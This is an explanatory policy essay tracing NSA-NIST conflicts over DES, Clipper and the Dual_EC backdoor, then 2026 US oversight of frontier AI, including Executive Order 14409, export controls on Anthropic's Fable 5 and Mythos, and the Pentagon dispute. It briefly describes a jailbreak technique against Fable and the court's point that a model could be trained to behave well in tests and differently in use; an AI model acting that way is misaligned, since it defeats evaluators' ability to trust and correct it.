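The S-boxes later counted in the NSA's favour. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The attack works poorly on DES but much better on a version with random S-boxes. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that his team had known about the attack since 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

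The defence of the NSA's role is therefore partly right. The NSA's experts checked the DES design against an attack that public researchers did not discover for another 16 years, and endorsed DES for some classified information. But IBM did most of the work on the S-boxes, and the short key was as weak as critics had warned. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

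### Reviewing academic papers

While the bureau was adopting DES, university researchers were inventing their own ciphers. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society by letter that academics who discussed such work might be breaking export laws. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

The NSA itself was responsible for two secrecy orders in 1978, under a 1951 law that let the head of a defence agency require the patent office to keep an invention secret. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and the other a radio scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three others. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already public. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, reasoning that in doubtful cases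 the agency should "err on the side of national security".

Inman wanted more control because foreign governments might learn from American research that the NSA could read their codes, and then change those codes. Researchers might also rediscover and publish the principles behind the NSA's own devices. These were serious concerns, but his legal powers were weak, since a secrecy order could apply only to people who had applied for a patent and had not yet published. In 1978 he indicated that he wanted authority similar to that of the AEC, which could classify atomic information no matter who had produced it.

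Civilian research funding gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would pay only for the part of his project that did not interest the NSA. The next day Inman called to say that the NSA wanted to fund the rest. Adleman had not applied to the NSA and feared that it might classify his results. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the NSA knew what it wanted from the foundation, while the foundation was still struggling to decide how to respond.

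Congress never extended the atomic secrecy model to cryptography. Instead, in 1981, a group of academics convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA raised few objections, and the system probably did little harm to research, but it could not stop anyone who was determined to publish. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to release a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

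### The Computer Security Act

In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government computers and communications. The directive covered classified information and also unclassified information that officials considered sensitive. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined "sensitive" so broadly that it could include economic, agricultural and financial data. Government officials visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about their foreign customers.

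Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency this much influence over civilian information. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards for civilian government computers. The Pentagon kept responsibility for classified and military systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", which let the bureau decide when it needed that advice.

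The National Bureau of Standards needed the NSA's help nearly all the time. In 1987 the NSA's programme for unclassified computer security had around 300 staff and $40 million a year, while the bureau's had 16 staff and about $1.1 million. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that set up a working group, with three members from each, to discuss standards before they were made public. Either agency could take a disagreement to higher officials, and ultimately to the President.

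On paper this was much like the Space Act's committee, with equal numbers from each side and a right of appeal, but the two civilian agencies had different resources. NASA had acquired laboratories and rocket engineers from the Army and a large budget from Congress. The bureau, renamed NIST in 1988, received a legal responsibility but had few people who could tell whether the NSA's advice was good. It could not simply hire such people from universities, because some of what they needed to know, such as which attacks the NSA could already carry out, was classified.

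The effect was visible by 1991, when NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic document. Much of the industry already used a method called RSA, but NIST's standard used a different one. A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act helped establish that the NSA had designed it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with a court's permission. The NSA had designed the chip and kept its cipher secret. The government kept a copy of each chip's permanent key for wiretaps and split it in two. NIST, a civilian standards agency, held one half, and the Treasury Department held the other.

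The chip encrypted each call with a fresh 80-bit key. At the start of the call, it sent a 128-bit block containing that key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, along with a 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The police could decrypt the block, read the serial number, collect the two halves of the permanent key and recover the key for the call. The receiving chip worked only if the checksum was correct.

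In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to make a false block that the other chip would accept. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random block passes about once in 65,536 attempts. His equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find one. The call was still encrypted with a strong cipher, but the police could not recover the key.

NIST had made the system a federal standard that February, although nearly all of the roughly 320 comments it received were hostile. The Computer Security Act had not stopped the plan, but it had failed by 1996 because few people outside the government bought the telephones.

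NIST did better with the replacement for DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs and attack each other's. NIST considered fifteen designs and in 2000 chose one by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA advised NIST and later approved the cipher for top-secret information. Because outsiders did much of the testing, NIST did not have to match the NSA's expertise by itself.

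### Dual_EC

NIST did not run such a competition for the random-number generators it standardised in 2006. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages. One of the four generators, Dual_EC, came from the NSA and relied on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, which makes it easy to multiply a point by a whole number, but working backwards from the result to find that number is practically impossible.

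The generator holds a secret number *s*. It computes the point *sQ* and outputs the first coordinate, leaving out 16 of its 256 bits. It then computes *sP* and uses the first coordinate of that point as the next secret number. The danger is that whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

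*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this in 2007, without accusing anyone of having done it. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. According to emails that NIST later released, a colleague on the project replied that *Q* was in essence the public half of a key whose private half was some random number, and that the NSA had blocked generating *Q* openly. NIST published the standard with the NSA's points anyway. The standard let users generate their own points, but companies that wanted federal certification had a strong reason to keep the NSA's.

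In September 2013 *The New York Times*, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had written the standard and worked to get it adopted. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it withdrew the generator in April 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows *d*, but the agency chose the points, resisted a method that would have ruled out a trapdoor, and promoted a generator much slower than the alternatives.

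To NIST, Dual_EC looked a lot like DES. In both cases the NSA endorsed unexplained numbers in a civilian standard, and outsiders suspected a backdoor. The DES numbers had made the cipher stronger, which gave NIST a reason to trust Dual_EC. NIST also lacked either the expertise or the confidence to insist on an explanation.

In July 2014 a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be ready to reject the NSA's advice, which federal law still required it to seek. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, was on the panel. In 1980 he had told a reporter he was shocked that the NSA wanted to fund Adleman's research.

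## Who oversees frontier AI today, civilian agencies or military ones?

In 2026 the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to test frontier AI models, much as NIST and the NSA had competed over ciphers. By the end of the year the NSA's director could decide which models needed special attention, and Commerce had shown that it could force a model off the market. Neither was acting under a law that Congress had written for AI.

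### Mythos and the rivalry in May

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations so that they could look for and repair weaknesses.

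A list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The NSA both attacks and defends computer systems, and Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that it was testing Mythos by mid-May.

On the civilian side, CAISI announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models. It already had 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. CAISI also oversaw a testing group that drew on the Pentagon, the NSA and several civilian departments, so its testers had some access to military expertise.

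Later that week CAISI took down the web page announcing the new agreements. The Washington Post's sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House and described a "knife fight" between Commerce and national security aides (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). The national cyber director, a White House official, had proposed an evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with it and that other countries would see its safety tests as a cover for weapons work.

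The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a civilian body, so the rivals differed less in whether they were civilian or military than in how openly they worked. CAISI published many of its findings, which a centre among the spy agencies probably would not have done.

President Trump was due to settle the matter on 21 May by signing an executive order. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, The Next Web reports. He cancelled the ceremony, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

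### Section 3 of the order

On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for examining models. CISA is the civilian agency that protects government networks and critical infrastructure. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

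The three agencies' first task was to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can attack and defend computers, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials. That phrase could refer to the threshold or to the decision on each model. In either case, the NSA's director makes the final decision on what counts as covered, and the order doesn't require him to consult Commerce about it.

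The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. Most news reports instead described 30 days of government access before public release.

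The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models.

The order reverses the civilian and military roles in the 1946 Act, which had civilian commissioners decide but required them to consult a committee of officers. Under the order, a military agency, the NSA, decides and consults mostly civilian officials. The NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, is a general, whereas a serving officer could not have sat on the AEC.

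| | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five civilian commissioners | The NSA's director |
| Who must be consulted | The Military Liaison Committee | Two White House officials, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials |
| If they disagree | The Secretary of War or of the Navy can appeal to the President | No procedure |
| Subject | All fissile material and atomic weapons | Models' cyber capabilities |
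| Force | Criminal penalties | Voluntary |
| How to change it | A new law | A new order |

The military makes the final decision today, but on a much narrower question than the one Congress settled in 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants and made the bombs, while the NSA's director only classifies models that belong to someone else. He classifies them only by their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Two of the three agencies that designed the system are civilian, and a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule in the order.

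### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

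Ted Budd, a senator from the President's Republican Party, criticized the halt in a letter to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on 26 June. He called the NSA's expertise critical but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI's reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

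There is a case for withholding a report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards, but a much weaker one for withholding a report that compares the general abilities of American and Chinese models. A civilian agency that tests in secret also loses its main difference from the NSA, which is that outsiders can check its work.

NIST continued its other AI work in public. In July it opened a platform that grades models in selected areas using data that NIST keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

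### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a public model, Fable 5. It also supplied Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

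Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

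The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and concerning one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had been unwilling to deal with the government's concerns.

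Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot tell who was right. But the letter gave no details of the danger, so the company had little specific to respond to.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in listed countries, including Russia and China, yet its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

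It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had ruled that potential access alone is not a release.

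Commerce can best reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival does then gain some of what makes the model valuable. But a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct a finished program's source code, and the rules do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The mere possibility of distillation is therefore a weak basis for control. A company that used the models sued on 23 June.

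In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and that this kind of letter did not need formal approval from the Pentagon (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. The letter was the government's most forceful action against an AI model in 2026, and it came from a civilian department.

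The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

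### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic's rival OpenAI also accepted restrictions soon after the June letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies instead of the public. This makes it less likely that the letter was only part of Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described their participation only as something the company had "shared with the government". OpenAI added that the process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and the people defending computer networks.

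OpenAI had shown officials the model the previous month. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed the company to launch it broadly. The government got access first, then a few trusted partners, then the public. This closely resembled the process in the order, although the agencies had not yet written the framework.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September Hale (2026) covered a lawsuit against federal agencies in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers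 from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

Journalists have learned a little about the framework's contents. Axios reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that nothing in the framework restricts open-weight models once their developers have released them. This makes some practical sense, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. But it means that closed models, which are the easiest to withdraw, get the closest scrutiny. It also does nothing about the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models.

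The NSA's role seems likely to grow. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

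### Why the NSA?

Supporters of the NSA's role point to its knowledge, much of which it cannot share. To test whether a model makes hacking easier, a tester has to compare what people can do with it to what skilled attackers can already do, and the best information about those attackers' abilities is classified. NIST had the same difficulty with ciphers in the 1990s. If the job moved to Commerce, the NSA's experts would not move with it, and a civilian agency that relied on their advice might decide very little for itself.

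Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. He thought the Commerce Department should have a role too. He also talked about making sure the NSA had "the most capable hacking tools", which is a different purpose from testing a product for safety. An agency that wants to use a model's abilities has a reason to keep secret some of what it learns from the model, including flaws it could exploit abroad.

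The order partly guards against this. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to check newly found flaws and coordinate repairs. But it does not require the NSA to disclose every flaw it finds.

Assessing a frontier model takes more than expertise in hacking. Uren points out that companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, on which the NSA is not the natural authority. He concludes that intelligence agencies should help assess models but should not control the process. Budd similarly proposes that CAISI and the NSA work together. This arrangement would work best if CAISI could publish its own conclusions, since otherwise nobody outside the government would know when the two disagreed.

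Journalists reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had. If it did, the request would resemble those its officials made to academics around 1980, when the NSA also had little legal power to insist.

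### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order, the June letter and the handling of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system with hardly any published rules and no explicit authority from Congress. The group concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president could use secret approvals to favour one company, or to give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

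The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary programme as an involuntary system of prior approval.

Officials can answer that the order explicitly rules out licensing, that the controls on Fable ended within three weeks, and that GPT-5.6 reached the public soon afterwards. Speed also mattered, because Anthropic had released a public version of Mythos within three months of calling the original too dangerous for general use, and Congress rarely writes a law that fast.

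Kessler's testimony makes it hard to call the programme voluntary in the ordinary sense, because he warned companies of what he could do if they stayed out. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway.

The two sides disagree more about the procedure for restricting models than about whether the government should have that power. Anthropic, whose models the government had just shut down, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure,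 court review and possible override by Congress.

The 1946 Act was far more severe than anything the government did in 2026, but it had such checks. Companies could read what it prohibited, people could challenge the commission's decisions in court, and a joint committee of Congress had a right to know what the commission was doing. The order, as is standard for executive orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Commerce Department's letter is also hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted export controls from the law under which courts normally review agencies' decisions.

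### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gave oversight of frontier AI to a civilian regulator. The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Union leaves military AI to national governments because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, whoever uses it. A private contractor's targeting software is exempt, but an army's system comes under the Act if the police also start to use it.

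A general-purpose model is hard to place in this scheme because its developer sells it for almost any purpose. The Act therefore regulates the model separately from the systems that people build with it. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the European market must document how it works and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Training Llama 3.1 took more than three times that many operations, so it falls into this category.

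The European Commission, the Union's civilian executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or recall a model. Commerce did roughly the same to Fable, but the Commission acts under a published law that lets a developer challenge a fine in court.

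If a European defence ministry buys a model that is also sold to businesses and builds it into a system for planning air strikes, the system is exempt from the Act, but the model's developer must still test the model and report incidents to the AI Office. The Office can therefore examine the model before and after the ministry buys it, but has no authority over how the ministry uses it to choose targets. A model commissioned solely for the ministry's own forces would probably fall outside the Act, although the exemption mentions only "systems".

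## Can an AI company set limits on military use?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was already in court against the Pentagon over two limits on military use. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

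### Limits on paper

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon got special versions, called Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the armed forces to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer systems, but never allowed the two forbidden uses.

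Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it could neither see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov nor shut the model down. For a long time the Pentagon showed no concern about the terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

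Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This is a technical claim about the product, and a better model could make it obsolete. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records about people than its staff could read, but a model can process them all. The surveillance argument is a judgment about the law, on which an AI company has no special authority.

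### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Six days earlier American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as Maduro's capture. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

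Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

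The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him this power. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

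### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the contract permits "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless said the Pentagon could not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

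OpenAI relied on engineering to enforce these limits. It provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. It also runs and updates software that checks for forbidden uses. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

The Decoder objected that "all lawful purposes" leaves a lot of room. The clause on autonomous weapons has the same weakness, because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it can change the limit without renegotiating the contract.

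OpenAI, however, kept more technical power than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. If the Pentagon's main fear had been a supplier that could interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who decides which uses are acceptable.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight AI companies' products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

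### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, in separate letters. Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that each law led to a different court. Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252, a military procurement law, in a federal district court in California, and the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that alone can hear such cases. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either power before the Anthropic designations.

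In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Her main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the government's only written justification. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

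The government's technical argument also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

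Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this meant covert acts and did not cover a company's open bargaining over a contract. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It relied instead on Michael, who was negotiating the contract. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

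The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI in an active conflict than to "financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

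Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motive did not matter. He also dismissed the company's argument that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones for ever.

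| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Any error was harmless, since Anthropic could object afterwards |
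| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and each view fits some of the evidence. The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment.

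Katsas's argument about future versions has some merit, because a developer could in principle train a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. But the argument applies to every AI supplier, so it gives little reason to single out Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

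On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argued that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which are normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond before they are designated.

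The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to all the national security agencies and covers how the government buys and uses AI. It came three days after Executive Order 14409, which deals with testing models' hacking abilities.

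The memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. Having several vendors would reduce the trouble any one company could cause by refusing to allow a use, which would give the government less reason to coerce it.

Agencies must also ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. By Lin's account, Claude Gov already met this standard because Anthropic could not access the model once it was installed. OpenAI's agreement is harder to reconcile with the rule because OpenAI runs and updates the safety software, though the Pentagon could approve the changes. The rule therefore favours giving the government its own copy of a model over giving it access to the supplier's servers, an arrangement similar to the custody of finished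 bombs that the armed forces once sought.

It is less clear whether the rule forbids limits like Anthropic's, which existed only in a contract. The memorandum does not use the phrase "all lawful uses", but it directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year. A cautious supplier would probably assume that it could lose the contract by insisting on such limits.

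On surveillance, the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and requires agencies to follow the Constitution and privacy law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls such assurances "lip service". They also don't address Amodei's worry about surveillance that outdated laws might allow.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and required it to review the policy every year. The existing version, from 2023, requires that such weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban them. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war (Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of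 AI* (2026)). The update could also change what OpenAI's contract allows, because the contract's clause on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy.

### DuPont and Union Carbide

The companies that made material for the first atomic bombs had no comparable dispute with the government. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. The government owned both plants and everything they produced. The companies supplied engineers and managers but had no say over whether, where or how the armed forces used the bombs.

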